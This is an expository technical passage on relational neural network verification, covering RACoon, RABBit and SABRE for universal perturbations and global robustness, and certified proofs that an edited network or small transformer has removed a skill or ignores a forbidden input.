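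If the minimum is positive, no single perturbation causes both errors. Banerjee and Singh prove that the minimum is positive whenever the two linear bounds are enough to rule out a common perturbation.

### The dual formula

The linear program treats the bounds as fixed. To tune the slopes, RACoon uses linear programming duality to derive a formula for the minimum that gradient methods can optimize.

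Take any weight λ between 0 and 1. A weighted average of two numbers is never larger than the larger number, so the larger bound is at least

λc₁ + (1 − λ)c₂ + (λL₁ + (1 − λ)L₂)·δ.

Only the last term depends on δ. Each coordinate of δ multiplies one coordinate of the combined vector λL₁ + (1 − λ)L₂, so the attacker's best choice is ε or −ε, whichever makes the product negative. This lowers the sum by ε times the absolute value of that coordinate. Adding up all coordinates gives

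G = λc₁ + (1 − λ)c₂ − ε·‖λL₁ + (1 − λ)L₂‖₁.

Every λ makes G a valid lower bound, and by duality the best λ makes it equal to the minimum of the linear program.

The formula adds the coefficient vectors before taking absolute values, so opposite coefficients cancel. For the earlier pair of margins, 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ with ε = 1, the weight λ = ½ gives 0.5 − |½ − ½| = 0.5. With λ = 1 or λ = 0, the formula uses only one image and gives that image's separate bound, 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Since λ can take either of these values, the best joint bound is never worse than the better separate bound.

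### Why the best slope for one image can be wrong for the pair

Let δ be a single number between −1 and 1, and let the margins be

m₁ = ReLU(δ + 0.5) − 0.3 and m₂ = 0.2 − δ.

An attacker can cause an error on the first image with δ = −1 and on the second with δ = 1. No single δ causes both errors, because the first requires δ ≤ −0.2 and the second requires δ ≥ 0.2.

The lower bound on the first margin is α·(δ + 0.5) − 0.3. In the worst case for this image, δ = −1, the bound equals −0.3 − 0.5α. A tool that tunes α for this image alone therefore chooses α = 0, which gives the constant bound −0.3. Because this bound doesn't depend on δ, it doesn't capture the fact that the perturbations that harm the second image help the first. At δ = 1 both bounds are negative, so the joint proof fails.

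With α = 1, the first bound is δ + 0.2. Its worst case is −0.8, much lower than before, but its coefficient of δ is now the negative of the second image's. With λ = ½ the coefficients cancel and G = 0.2, so the proof succeeds, even though optimizing each image's bound separately would rule out α = 1.

Banerjee and Singh observed the same effect in four small trained networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR10, using pairs of images they picked. In all four cases, joint tuning ruled out a common perturbation after separate tuning had failed to. Solving the linear program after separate tuning didn't help enough. For one MNIST network, it raised the bound from −0.2 to −0.05, which is still negative.

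### Tuning the slopes by gradient ascent

In a real network, c₁ and L₁ depend on the slopes of all unstable neurons in the first execution, and c₂ and L₂ on those in the second. RACoon maximises G over both sets of slopes and λ together. It runs 20 steps of Adam, a standard gradient method, keeping every slope in its permitted range. The bound is valid even if the search doesn't find the best values.

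For n images, the weights λ₁, …, λₙ are non-negative and add up to 1, and the formula becomes

G = λ₁c₁ + … + λₙcₙ − ε·‖λ₁L₁ + … + λₙLₙ‖₁.

With ten classes, each image has nine possible wrong classes, so a group of four images has 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations of errors. RACoon tunes the slopes for only one combination. For each image, it picks the wrong class with the lowest initial bound, which is the most likely error. It then reuses the tuned slopes to compute bounds for the other wrong classes. These bounds may be looser, but they are still valid.

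Each of RACoon's linear bounds holds for one image by itself, and the executions influence one another only through the choice of slopes. RACoon adds no constraints between the hidden layers of different executions, whereas RaVeN does so using DiffPoly's bounds on differences.

### Choosing which images to tune together

Twenty images form more than a million groups, too many to tune. RACoon first runs an ordinary verifier on each image and sets aside those it proves safe. Banerjee and Singh prove that this step doesn't change the final count, since no perturbation can cause an error on those images.

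RACoon takes the six images from the rest that came closest to a proof and tunes every group of at most four of them. There are 56 such groups, and each image belongs to 26 of them.

All the resulting bounds go into a MILP like that of Zeng and colleagues, except that an image can now have many linear bounds for the same wrong class, each from a different group. The solver may count an error on an image only if, for some wrong class, none of these bounds is positive at the chosen δ. The original bounds remain in the MILP, so RACoon's result is never worse than it would be without joint tuning.

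On four MNIST networks, Banerjee and Singh varied the number of images and the size of the groups. For an ordinarily trained network with ε = 0.1, going from two images to seven raised certified accuracy from 26.5% to 34.5%. Allowing groups of four instead of only pairs never added more than one percentage point on any network. Most of the gain therefore comes from pairs, which also take less time to tune.

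### Results on universal perturbations

The main experiments used 14 convolutional networks with 60,000 to 2.5 million parameters. Each test used 20 random MNIST images or 10 random CIFAR10 images, and Banerjee and Singh averaged the certified accuracy over ten tests. In the next table, "shared δ" is the method of Zeng and colleagues. COLT, IBP and DiffAI are training methods that make networks more robust and easier to verify.

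| Network and training | ε | Each image alone | Shared δ | Shared δ, slopes tuned separately | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, ordinary | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48% | 50.5% | 54% |
| MNIST, small, COLT | 0.15 | 69% | 69% | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| MNIST, medium, IBP | 0.2 | 80.5% | 82% | 91% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR10, small, ordinary | 1/255 | 52% | 55% | 55% | 58% |
| CIFAR10, small, IBP | 6/255 | 17% | 17% | 29% | 39% |
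| CIFAR10, medium, IBP | 3/255 | 46% | 50% | 63% | 71% |
| CIFAR10, large, DiffAI | 3/255 | 17% | 20% | 25% | 25% |

The largest gain that Banerjee and Singh report over Zeng and colleagues is 22 percentage points, on the small IBP network for CIFAR10. Zeng and colleagues' method does not tune slopes, and tuning them separately for each image accounts for 12 of the 22 points. On the large CIFAR10 network, joint tuning gave no further gain over separate tuning. Averaged over all 14 networks, RACoon's advantage over Zeng and colleagues is about 10 points, and a little under half of it comes from tuning the slopes jointly across images.

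RACoon took 2 to 12 seconds per test, while the method of Zeng and colleagues took 1 to 3.5 seconds. RACoon can also skip the MILP, because a group without a common perturbation always contains at least one correctly classified image. Skipping it lowered the certified accuracy by at most four points and, for the ordinary CIFAR10 network, cut the time from 7 to 3 seconds.

Better certificates for a sample also improve the statistical guarantee for new images. For the COLT network and samples of 50 images, Zeng and colleagues' theorem guaranteed, at 90% confidence, an accuracy of 49.8% using their own bounds and 65.6% using RACoon's.

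### Strings of digits

Banerjee and Singh also tested RACoon on strings of zeros and ones, as in the experiments with RaVeN. A shared perturbation is realistic for such strings because a faulty scanner might distort all its images in the same way. They measured errors by the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ.

The largest possible Hamming distance between the true string and the network's reading is the length of the string minus the smallest number of correctly classified digits. The same bounds and almost the same MILP therefore apply, but now a lower result is better. For strings of 20 digits, the verifiers proved these limits on the number of errors:

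| Network and training | ε | Each image alone | Shared δ | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | 0.1 | 19 | 18 | 16 |
| Small, COLT | 0.2 | 17 | 17 | 10 |
| Small, IBP | 0.14 | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| Medium, IBP | 0.3 | 12 | 11 | 3 |

Each of these proofs took RACoon less than 5 seconds. The guarantee for the ordinarily trained network is still weak, since it allows errors on 16 of the 20 digits.

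### Adding branch and bound

Tuning the slopes cannot remove all of the error in a relaxation. Where a ReLU lowers the margin, the verifier needs an upper bound on the ReLU's output. The upper edge of the triangle has no slope to tune, so the verifier has to split the neuron into its active and inactive cases. RACoon doesn't split neurons, and α,β-CROWN splits them only for each execution separately.

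Later in 2024, Suresh, Banerjee and Singh combined splitting with joint bounds in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*. Their tool, RABBit, uses two algorithms, which they call strong bounding and strong branching.

Both handle splits as α,β-CROWN does. Suppose a subproblem covers only the cases where a neuron's input z is at least 0. For any β ≥ 0, the verifier may subtract β·z from a lower bound on the margin, because this can only lower the bound within the subproblem. In the other subproblem, where z is at most 0, it may add β·z. Since z depends on the image's pixels, the extra term changes the coefficients of the linear bound. The verifier can tune β along with the slopes to tighten the bound for the subproblem.

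### Strong bounding

Strong bounding can prove that a group of images has no common perturbation. It makes one copy of the network for each image and splits neurons in all the copies. In each resulting subproblem, it maximises the dual formula over the slopes, the new β values and the weights λ. If the result is positive in every subproblem, the network always classifies at least one image in the group correctly.

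The following example has one neuron per image, with δ between −1 and 1:

m₁ = 0.4 − ReLU(δ) and m₂ = 0.4 − ReLU(−δ).

One of the margins is always 0.4, because δ and −δ cannot both be positive. But the upper edges of the triangles give only

m₁ ≥ −0.1 − δ/2 and m₂ ≥ −0.1 + δ/2.

Both bounds are −0.1 at δ = 0, so RACoon cannot prove anything. Strong bounding splits on the input of the first image's neuron, which is δ. The margin m₁ is then exactly 0.4 if δ ≤ 0 and exactly 0.4 − δ if δ ≥ 0. In the second case, weighting m₁ by 1/3 and the bound on m₂ by 2/3 cancels δ and leaves 0.067. Since 0.4 and 0.067 are both positive, one split completes the proof.

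However, the number of subproblems grows quickly with the size of the group. If strong bounding distinguishes 10 cases for each of four images, it must solve 10⁴ = 10,000 subproblems to cover every combination. With the same budget, a verifier that handles the images one at a time could examine 2,500 cases per image.

A proof for a group also gives the MILP less information than linear bounds would. It establishes that at least one image is classified correctly, but not which one or for which perturbations. Passing on the linear bounds from every subproblem instead would make the MILP too large to solve.

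### Strong branching

Strong branching splits the neurons of one image at a time. It starts with linear bounds whose coefficients RACoon has already tuned for useful groups, keeps those coefficients fixed, and uses splitting only to improve the constant term.

Let L be the fixed coefficients for one image. The best constant is the smallest value of m − L·δ over all permitted perturbations. Branch and bound computes a lower limit on this value. In each subproblem, a newly tuned bound c′ + L′·δ on the margin gives the constant

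c′ − ε·‖L′ − L‖₁,

and the smallest constant over all subproblems is valid for the whole region. However many subproblems strong branching solves, it returns the same number of linear bounds as it started with, so the MILP remains small.

RACoon links the executions when it chooses the coefficients and again in the MILP, but not during splitting, which loses some proofs. In the example with m₁ = 0.4 − ReLU(δ), a linear lower bound can be at most 0.4 at δ = −1 and at most −0.6 at δ = 1, so it is at most −0.1 at the midpoint, δ = 0. The same is true for m₂. Strong branching therefore cannot prove this pair however many neurons it splits, whereas strong bounding needs only one split.

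### How RABBit combines them

RABBit first runs RACoon. It then applies strong branching to the images that came closest to being proved safe, up to 10 for CIFAR10 and 24 for MNIST, and sets aside any that branching proves safe. It spends the remaining time on strong bounding, starting with the groups for which RACoon's joint bound was highest.

The final MILP contains the improved linear bounds and one constraint for each group that strong bounding has proved. If zᵢ is 1 when image i counts as correct and 0 otherwise, the constraint for a proved group is that its zᵢ add up to at least 1. Such constraints reinforce each other. If RABBit proves all three pairs among three images, then

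z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1, z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1 and z₂ + z₃ ≥ 1,

so at least two of the three images are correct.

With unlimited time, strong bounding on every possible group of images would determine the exact worst-case accuracy, because the worst-case number of errors is the size of the largest group that a single perturbation can misclassify. RABBit considers only groups of the selected images, so it is incomplete.

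### Results for RABBit

Suresh and colleagues tested RABBit on nine networks. For each, they drew ten batches of 50 images that the network classifies correctly without a perturbation, and gave every verifier up to 50 minutes per batch. These are six of the results for certified accuracy. SABR is another certified training method.

| Network and training | ε | RACoon | α,β-CROWN | Strong bounding | Strong branching | RABBit |
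|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, small, ordinary | 1/255 | 45.4% | 62.2% | 63.8% | 63.2% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR10, small, DiffAI | 5/255 | 51.6% | 53.8% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR10, small, CITRUS | 2/255 | 78.8% | 79.2% | 82.8% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR10, large, DiffAI | 2/255 | 54.8% | 61.2% | 62.8% | 62.6% | 63.0% |
| MNIST, small, SABR | 0.15 | 45.8% | 50.4% | 62.6% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
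| MNIST, small, CITRUS | 0.15 | 44.6% | 73.0% | 74.0% | 73.4% | 74.6% |

RABBit certified 5 to 30 percentage points more than RACoon and 1 to 13 points more than α,β-CROWN. The 13-point lead was on the SABR network, where RABBit led GCP-CROWN, a related tool that adds further constraints to the relaxation, by 3 points. RABBit certified 0.6 to 4.8 points more than the best older verifier for each network.

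α,β-CROWN did better than RACoon on all nine networks, even though it let the attacker choose a different perturbation for every image. When a verifier has a minute per image, splitting neurons can thus matter more than linking the executions. RACoon is still useful when time is short, because it finishes within seconds. On three small CIFAR10 networks, Suresh and colleagues also recorded the certified accuracy over time, and RABBit was ahead of α,β-CROWN throughout.

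On each network, the two algorithms' results differed by less than one point, and combining them gave slightly better results than either alone.

A separate test compared RABBit with RaVeN on batches of five images, because RaVeN is slow on larger batches. RABBit certified 3 to 16 points more than RaVeN on the five networks tested. RACoon's results were up to 3 points below RaVeN's, so bounding the differences between hidden neurons captures some relations that joint tuning misses.

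Neither RACoon nor RABBit scales to networks trained on ImageNet. RABBit also splits only on the sign of a neuron in a single execution. Fukuda and colleagues argue that this is not the best choice for global robustness, which depends on the differences between executions, so they split on those differences instead.

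## Splitting on differences instead of single neurons

In 2026, Fukuda and colleagues built SABRE, a branch-and-bound verifier for global robustness. It starts from RaVeN's bounds on two executions and their differences. If these are too loose to prove the property, SABRE picks a hidden neuron and splits the problem into two cases, Δz ≥ 0 and Δz ≤ 0, where Δz = z′ − z is the difference between the neuron's inputs in the two executions.

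### What each split achieves

The possible pairs (Δz, Δy) for a ReLU form a bow tie, and a relaxation has to cover it with one convex region. If Δz lies between −r and r, the smallest such region has twice the area of the bow tie. Splitting on the sign of Δz divides the bow tie into two triangles, 0 ≤ Δy ≤ Δz and Δz ≤ Δy ≤ 0, which linear constraints describe exactly.

The following network shows how this differs from splitting on the sign of z in one execution, as RABBit does:

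N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and each may change by at most 0.1. The output can change by at most 0.2, but a linear program with triangle relaxations and bounds on the differences gives a bound of 0.3. It reaches 0.3 when x₁ rises by 0.1 and x₂ stays the same. Both neurons' inputs then rise by 0.1, but the relaxation allows each neuron's output to rise by 0.15.

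| Splits | Proved range of the output difference |
|---|---|
| None | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Signs of z₁ and z₂ in the first execution | −0.2 to 0.3 |
| Signs of Δz₁ and Δz₂ | −0.2 to 0.2 |

Once the sign of z is known, the first execution's output y is exact, but the second execution's output y′ is still relaxed. In this case, that gives an exact lower bound on y′ − y, but an exact upper bound also requires splits in the second execution. A split on the difference tightens both bounds at once.

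Fukuda and colleagues compare the two kinds of split on a tiny example network. When they split on one neuron in one execution, the output difference lies between −0.15 and 0.15. When they split on the difference between that neuron's values in the two executions, it lies between −0.067 and 0.15. The second interval appears to describe only one of the two cases. Swapping the two inputs turns one case into the other and reverses the sign of the output difference, so the other case should give −0.15 to 0.067. One such split therefore doesn't yet prove a smaller tolerance δ, but it leaves two narrower problems for further splits.

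By the same symmetry, a proof of one case also proves the other. SABRE's published algorithm queues both cases, so it could skip half of its search.

### The linear program for a subproblem

A subproblem is the original problem plus sign conditions, such as Δz ≥ 0 for one neuron and Δz ≤ 0 for another. For each subproblem, SABRE minimizes and maximizes the output difference with a linear program. The program includes both copies of the network, the differences between them, RaVeN's bounds on Δy, and the subproblem's sign conditions. It constrains each unstable ReLU to lie below the upper edge of its triangle and above a single line y = α·z, rather than above both lower edges.

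If both results lie between −δ and δ, SABRE has proved the subproblem. Otherwise, as in ordinary branch and bound, it checks the solver's pair of inputs on the real network and, if they are a false alarm, splits on another difference.

### Estimating the gain of a split

SABRE estimates which split is best, because trying every candidate would mean solving new linear programs for thousands of neurons. It adapts BaBSR, a scoring rule that *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) introduced for single executions.

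BaBSR relies on the dual of the linear program. Every feasible solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum, and *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) showed that a single backward pass through the network can compute such a bound. The bound is a sum with separate terms for each neuron, so one can see how much each relaxation lowers it.

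Suppose the backward pass reaches an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, and its output y has the coefficient −a, with a > 0. A lower bound on −a·y needs an upper bound on y, so the pass replaces y with the upper edge u·(z − l)/(u − l). This adds the constant

a·u·l/(u − l),

which is negative because l is. For z between −1 and 1, it lowers the bound by 1 if a = 2 and by only 0.05 if a = 0.1. Splitting on the sign of z removes this loss, so the neuron with a = 2 is the better choice. BaBSR also accounts for the constant b that the neuron adds to its weighted sum, because b's effect on the bound changes too. It ignores how a split would tighten the bounds of other neurons.

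In SABRE's dual formula, each neuron has terms for the first copy, the second copy and the difference. If Δz lies between l and u, and Δy has a coefficient of size a, relaxing the difference adds a loss of a·u·|l|/(u − l). For Δz between −0.1 and 0.1 and a = 2, this is 0.1. Fixing the sign of Δz removes this loss, because the bounds on Δy become 0 and Δz, which have no constant term. If the split also fixes the sign of z or z′, the score includes the change in their terms. All these numbers are available after the backward pass, so scoring a neuron takes constant time.

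Verifiers for single executions now spend more computation on this choice. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard rule uses BaBSR only to shortlist splits, then simulates each one. The paper's method simulates two splits in a row near the top of the search, where a bad choice causes the most repeated work, and solves up to 57% more problems. SABRE does not simulate splits, so similar techniques might improve it.

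### Why fixing every difference is not enough

Splitting on individual neurons eventually decides every verification question, but SABRE is not guaranteed to. Even when the sign of every difference is known, z and z′ can each be positive or negative, so the program still relaxes their ReLUs.

The function from the introduction to bound propagation is an example:

N(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between −1 and 1.

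The network's slope is 0, 1 or −1, so changing x by at most 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1. Both neurons have the same difference Δz = x′ − x, so there are only two cases: x rises or x falls. When x falls, the constraints allow the first ReLU's output to stay the same, which happens only if x ≤ 0. They also allow the second ReLU's output to fall by 0.1, which requires x ≥ 0.6. The program permits both at once, so its upper bound on the rise in the network's output is 0.2. No difference is left to split, so SABRE can never prove a tolerance such as δ = 0.15, although that tolerance holds.

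Fukuda and colleagues accept this limitation because a hard problem usually has more differences than SABRE can split in the available time. They leave a method for choosing between the two kinds of split to future work. The difficulty would be deciding when to switch.

### Results on 817 problems

The experiments used networks from five standard benchmarks. The ACAS Xu network has 305 neurons. MNIST-F, a fully connected digit classifier, has 1,034 neurons, and MNIST-C, a convolutional one, has 9,518. The CIFAR network has 4,862 neurons, and the network for GTSRB, a traffic sign dataset, has 6,287. The time limit per problem was 7 minutes for ACAS Xu, 10 minutes for MNIST, and 30 minutes, one hour or two hours for CIFAR and GTSRB, depending on ε.

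RaVeN solved 115 problems on its own. Fukuda and colleagues then ran four branch-and-bound methods on the rest. Two split on individual neurons. One chooses neurons with ordinary BaBSR scores, much as RABBit does, and the other uses SABRE's dual formula. A third splits on randomly chosen differences.

| Benchmark | Problems | RaVeN | Individual, BaBSR | Individual, dual formula | Random differences | SABRE |
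|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | +12 | +9 | +44 | +67 |
| MNIST-F | 156 | 31 | +23 | +27 | +44 | +54 |
| MNIST-C | 156 | 23 | +6 | +8 | +11 | +27 |
| CIFAR | 158 | 10 | +28 | +31 | +8 | +23 |
| GTSRB | 117 | 9 | +24 | +23 | +9 | +33 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | +93 | +98 | +116 | +204 |

SABRE solved about twice as many additional problems as either individual method. On ACAS Xu and MNIST, even random splits on differences beat carefully chosen splits on individual neurons. On CIFAR and GTSRB, random splits did worst, so the choice of difference matters more there.

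Even with SABRE, 498 of the 817 problems remained open, partly because linear programs are slow. On MNIST-C, each problem SABRE solved took an average of 26 subproblems and two thirds of the 10-minute limit, or roughly 15 seconds per subproblem.

Individual splitting might do better in a different implementation. In the two-input example, splits in the first execution alone prove the lower bound of −0.2. Since swapping the inputs reverses the sign of the output difference, this also proves the upper bound of 0.2. But the argument works only with the full triangle, and SABRE's linear program has only one lower line for each unstable ReLU. SABRE also requires both bounds to hold in every subproblem.

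Fukuda and colleagues also searched for the largest ε that each method could certify. On ACAS Xu and MNIST-F, SABRE certified a positive distance for many problems where no other method did. Across all benchmarks, its average lead over each competitor was between 0.26 and 0.38 standard deviations, usually considered a small to medium effect. On GTSRB, SABRE and the individual method that uses BaBSR each did better on five problems.

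### Why CIFAR is different

On CIFAR, the individual methods won overall, but the result depended on ε:

| ε | Individual, BaBSR | Individual, dual formula | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| 2/256 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 3/256 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The loss formula suggests a reason. If Δz lies between −r and r, relaxing the difference introduces a loss of a·r/2. This loss is small when the inputs are very close, so removing it gains little. Fukuda and colleagues likewise conclude that splitting on differences works better when the differences are larger.

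However, the input box grew with ε, since its half-width was always two, three or four times ε, and the time limit also rose from 30 minutes to two hours. The effects of these changes cannot be separated using the table alone.

It also remains unclear why the reversal appeared only on CIFAR. Fukuda and colleagues attribute it to the CIFAR network's larger number of unstable neurons, which they say makes the gain from each split on a difference small. They do not publish a count for this network. They do report counts from an experiment in which only some of the inputs could change, with 45 problems at each level:

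| Share of inputs that can change | Unstable ReLUs, out of 2,068 | Individual, BaBSR | Individual, dual formula | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 17 | 39 | 40 | 41 |
| 25% | 36 | 28 | 28 | 40 |
| 50% | 83 | 20 | 18 | 35 |
| 100% | 406 | 15 | 17 | 24 |

The total of 2,068 is exactly twice the size of the MNIST-F network, so these counts probably come from two copies of it. As the number of unstable neurons rose 24-fold, SABRE solved fewer problems but stayed ahead. Its lead was smallest when the fewest neurons were unstable. A large number of unstable neurons therefore does not by itself explain the CIFAR result.

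### How global the proofs are

In SABRE's image benchmarks, the domain Ω is a small box around one seed image from the dataset, not the space of all images. For MNIST and CIFAR, the maximum difference between each pixel and the seed ranges from 2/256 to 12/256, depending on the problem, and the maximum distance between the two inputs ranges from 1/256 to 3/256.

A proof therefore covers all pairs of close images near one photograph and gives no guarantee for other photographs. It still establishes more than local robustness, which compares each image only with the seed. But the largest possible distance between two images in the box is only four to eight times ε, compared with at least 85 times ε in the space of all images.

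The ACAS Xu problems are closer to the usual meaning of "global". Their domains come from the operating ranges in the original benchmark, and ε is 0.1. SABRE's lead over individual splitting was also largest on this benchmark.

Athavale and colleagues cover a much larger domain for their activity-recognition network, in which each of the 561 inputs can take any value from −1 to 1. Their tool, TwoSafe, refines its bounds by splitting the inputs rather than the neurons. Simply cutting the domain in half would miss pairs with one input on each side of the cut. TwoSafe therefore describes the two inputs with a shared part and two small separate parts. For the domain [0, 1] and ε = 0.1, this gives

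x = 0.5 + 0.45·e₀ + 0.05·e₁ and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45·e₀ + 0.05·e₂,

where e₀, e₁ and e₂ each range from −1 to 1. Splitting e₀ at 0 produces one subproblem with inputs from 0 to 0.55 and another with inputs from 0.45 to 1. Because the two overlap, every pair of inputs at most 0.1 apart lies entirely in at least one of them.

TwoSafe completed all its proofs for the activity-recognition network without splitting. For ACAS Xu, proofs of the symmetric confidence-based property took between 2,838 and 168,798 splits. These results are not directly comparable with SABRE's, because the two tools prove different properties over different domains. Athavale and colleagues note that global robustness has no standard set of benchmarks.

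## Proving that an output ignores part of the input

Unlike global robustness, noninterference lets part of the input change by any amount. Let p be the allowed part of a network's input and s the forbidden part, such as a loan applicant's income and gender. The network f is noninterferent on a domain if

for all p, s, s′ in the domain: f(p, s) = f(p, s′).

This guarantee covers only the direct use of s. If p contains the applicant's occupation, and occupation correlates with gender, a noninterferent network can still treat men and women differently on average.

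### Ignoring an input that is connected to the output

A network certainly ignores s if no path of non-zero weights leads from s to the output. A program can check this by following the connections, without a solver. But a network can also ignore an input that feeds every part of the calculation:

f(s) = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) − s.

For s ≥ 0 this is s − 0 − s, and for s ≤ 0 it is 0 − (−s) − s, so the output is always 0.

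Simple bounds are too loose to prove this. For s between −1 and 1, both ReLUs return values between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic places f between −2 and 2. The triangle relaxation narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5. Splitting on the sign of s shows that f is exactly 0 in both cases.

A neuron that never switches on can also block a path. ReLU(s − 2) is 0 whenever s ≤ 2, and intervals are enough for the proof in this case.

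### Certified influence

The influence of s on f is the largest value of

|f(p, s) − f(p, s′)|

over all p, s and s′ in the domain. A network is noninterferent exactly when the influence is 0. A certified influence is a proved upper bound on this number.

The two-copy encoding can provide an upper bound on the influence of s, which is the most the output f can change when s varies and p stays fixed. Both copies of the network receive the same p, and each has its own s. The solver searches for values with f(p, s) − f(p, s′) > κ. If there are none, the influence is at most κ. Binary search brings κ close to the true influence but never quite reaches 0, so proving exact noninterference, meaning that the output ignores s entirely, takes a query with κ = 0.

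Relaxations are poorly suited to this last query, because two relaxed copies of a network can give different outputs even for identical inputs. Difference variables help with neurons that depend only on p, since the difference between the two copies is exactly 0 there. They help less with neurons that s reaches, because s and s′ can be far apart.

### Switching off a skill

Developers sometimes switch off some of a trained network's neurons to remove an unwanted ability, then test whether that ability is gone and the useful ones remain. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) replaces these tests with proofs based on certified influence.

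In the simplest case, a network has one output for an unwanted skill A and one for a useful skill B. A skill is active when its output is above 0. The edit removes A if A's output is at most 0 for every input in a region, and it preserves B if B's output still has the correct sign throughout B's own regions.

Removal is a property of single executions, so it differs from noninterference. For s between 0 and 1, the output s/10 − 1 depends on s but never activates the skill, whereas a constant output of 1 ignores s and always activates it. Uddin and colleagues call independence the stronger guarantee, although it does not imply removal.

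The proofs use Z3, a solver that decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic has a solution. Each weight becomes an exact fraction, and each ReLU becomes a choice between two cases. For networks of this kind, the method is sound and complete.

On a two-input network with 16 hidden neurons, switching off A's neurons reduced the influence of the forbidden input from 22 to less than 0.001. In a second network, where the neurons for the two skills were deliberately entangled, the solver proved that the edit removed A too, but the influence fell only from 63 to 10. A's output stayed below the threshold but still varied strongly with the forbidden input.

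### An influence of exactly zero

The transformer is the architecture behind modern language models. It represents each token (a word or symbol) by a list of numbers called an embedding, and its attention heads pass information between token positions. Standard transformers use exponentials and divisions, which Z3's linear arithmetic cannot express. Uddin and colleagues therefore built a small piecewise-linear transformer that takes six tokens as input and has two attention heads and eight numbers per embedding.

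The forbidden feature was the quotation marks in the text. The edit switched off one attention head and three neurons outside it. Switching off only the head, or only those three neurons, left skill A active.

The proof covers every possible token sequence, with a small amount of noise added to the embeddings. It lets each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens, because encoding the choice of tokens with true-or-false variables was too slow at every size tried. The mixtures allow inputs that cannot occur, but they include every real sequence, so the proof remains sound.

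The two-copy query let the quotation marks differ between the copies but kept the noise the same in both. The solver proved that the quotation marks had an influence of exactly 0. This proof worked for larger noise than the proof of removal, which held for noise of up to about 0.016, probably because noise can push A's output above 0 but does so equally in both copies.

Another small transformer computed two separate sums modulo 5. Uddin and colleagues defined removal of one sum as independence of its output from the two numbers being added, because "at most 0" does not describe a network that can no longer add. They proved this independence for noise of up to 0.05, the largest amount they tried. The other sum remained correct on all 625 possible inputs without noise, and they proved that it tolerates noise of at least 0.002.

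Instead of switching neurons off, developers can use steering, which adds a constant to the neurons' inputs. Subtracting a large enough constant t keeps a neuron off for every input, but a smaller one may leave it active on some inputs. A larger t isn't always better, either. Uddin and colleagues give an example with the output

−1 + 4·ReLU(1 − t) − 4·ReLU(2 − t) + 2·ReLU(3 − t).

It is 1 at t = 0, −1 at t = 1, 1 at t = 2 and −1 at t = 3, so the skill disappears, returns and disappears again as the steering gets stronger. On the transformer with quotation marks, no steering strength removed A while preserving B.

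### How far exact proofs reach

To find the limits of the exact solver, Uddin and colleagues gave it a simpler, one-copy question about unedited transformers of different sizes, with 300 seconds per query:

| Numbers per token | Heads | Tokens | Without noise | With noise up to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 32 s | 155 s |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 40 s | 230 s |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | relaxation too loose | relaxation too loose |
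| 12 | 1 | 6 | 31 s | no answer |
| 16 | 1 | 6 | 120 s | no answer |
| 16 | 2 | 8 | no answer | no answer |

The largest case it solved with noise has 6 · 8 = 48 noise variables. Bound propagation reached 448 on a standard transformer with two layers, four heads and 64 numbers per token. It proved removal for noise up to 0.0091, and the weakest noise at which an attack succeeded was 0.03, so the true limit lies between the two. For preservation, the proved limits were 0.0079 and 0.0098, and the attacks succeeded at 0.05 and 0.1.

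These proofs cover only removal and preservation. Uddin and colleagues report no certified influence for the larger transformer. The noise is also tiny compared with a change of wording, since replacing one token moves the embedding at least 324 times as far as the proof for removal allows.

Applying the method to a dangerous ability would raise a different problem, which is how to define the ability. Quotation marks are easy to identify in an input, and addition has a correct answer, but nobody has a comparably clear definition of, say, harmful advice.

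### Why passing tests does not prove removal

Uddin and colleagues also prove that no finite set of tests can certify removal. For any such set, there is a network and an edit that passes every test and preserves B everywhere, yet leaves A active on some inputs. These inputs can make up an arbitrarily small share of the region.

The proof uses a tent-shaped function made from three ReLUs:

tent(x) = β·(ReLU(x − c + w) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w)).

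The function tent(x) is 0 up to c − w, rises to βw at c, falls back to 0 at c + w and stays there. Any finite set of test inputs leaves gaps on the number line, and the tent can be narrow enough to fit inside one. If A's output after the edit is tent(x) − βw/2, it is then negative at every test input but positive whenever x is less than w/2 from c.

Choosing each test based on earlier outputs doesn't help. Suppose a deterministic tester approves a network from which A has actually been removed. Adding a tall tent between the tested inputs brings A back without changing any output the tester saw, so the tester runs the same tests and approves again. A deterministic tester that sees only outputs must therefore either approve some bad edits or reject all good ones. The same argument applies to noninterference, because a tent in s can make the output depend on s without changing any of the tested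 outputs.

In their demonstration, an edited network passed tests at all 40,401 points of a 201 × 201 grid and on 300 random inputs. The solver proved that B was preserved but found an input on which A was still active. That input lay in a band 0.0006 wide, between grid points 0.002 apart. The two-copy query also found a violating pair and bounded the influence at 0.60, the height of the tent.

A tent this high and narrow has a slope of 1,000. The theorem depends on the tester having no limit on the slope. If the output can change by at most K per unit of distance, and every input is within distance h of a test input, then removal is proved when every test output is −K·h or lower. But finding a valid K requires access to the weights, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

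The theorem does not cover random testing, which also has trouble finding small pockets. If A remains on one millionth of the region, 1,000 uniformly random tests have about a 99.9% chance of missing it.

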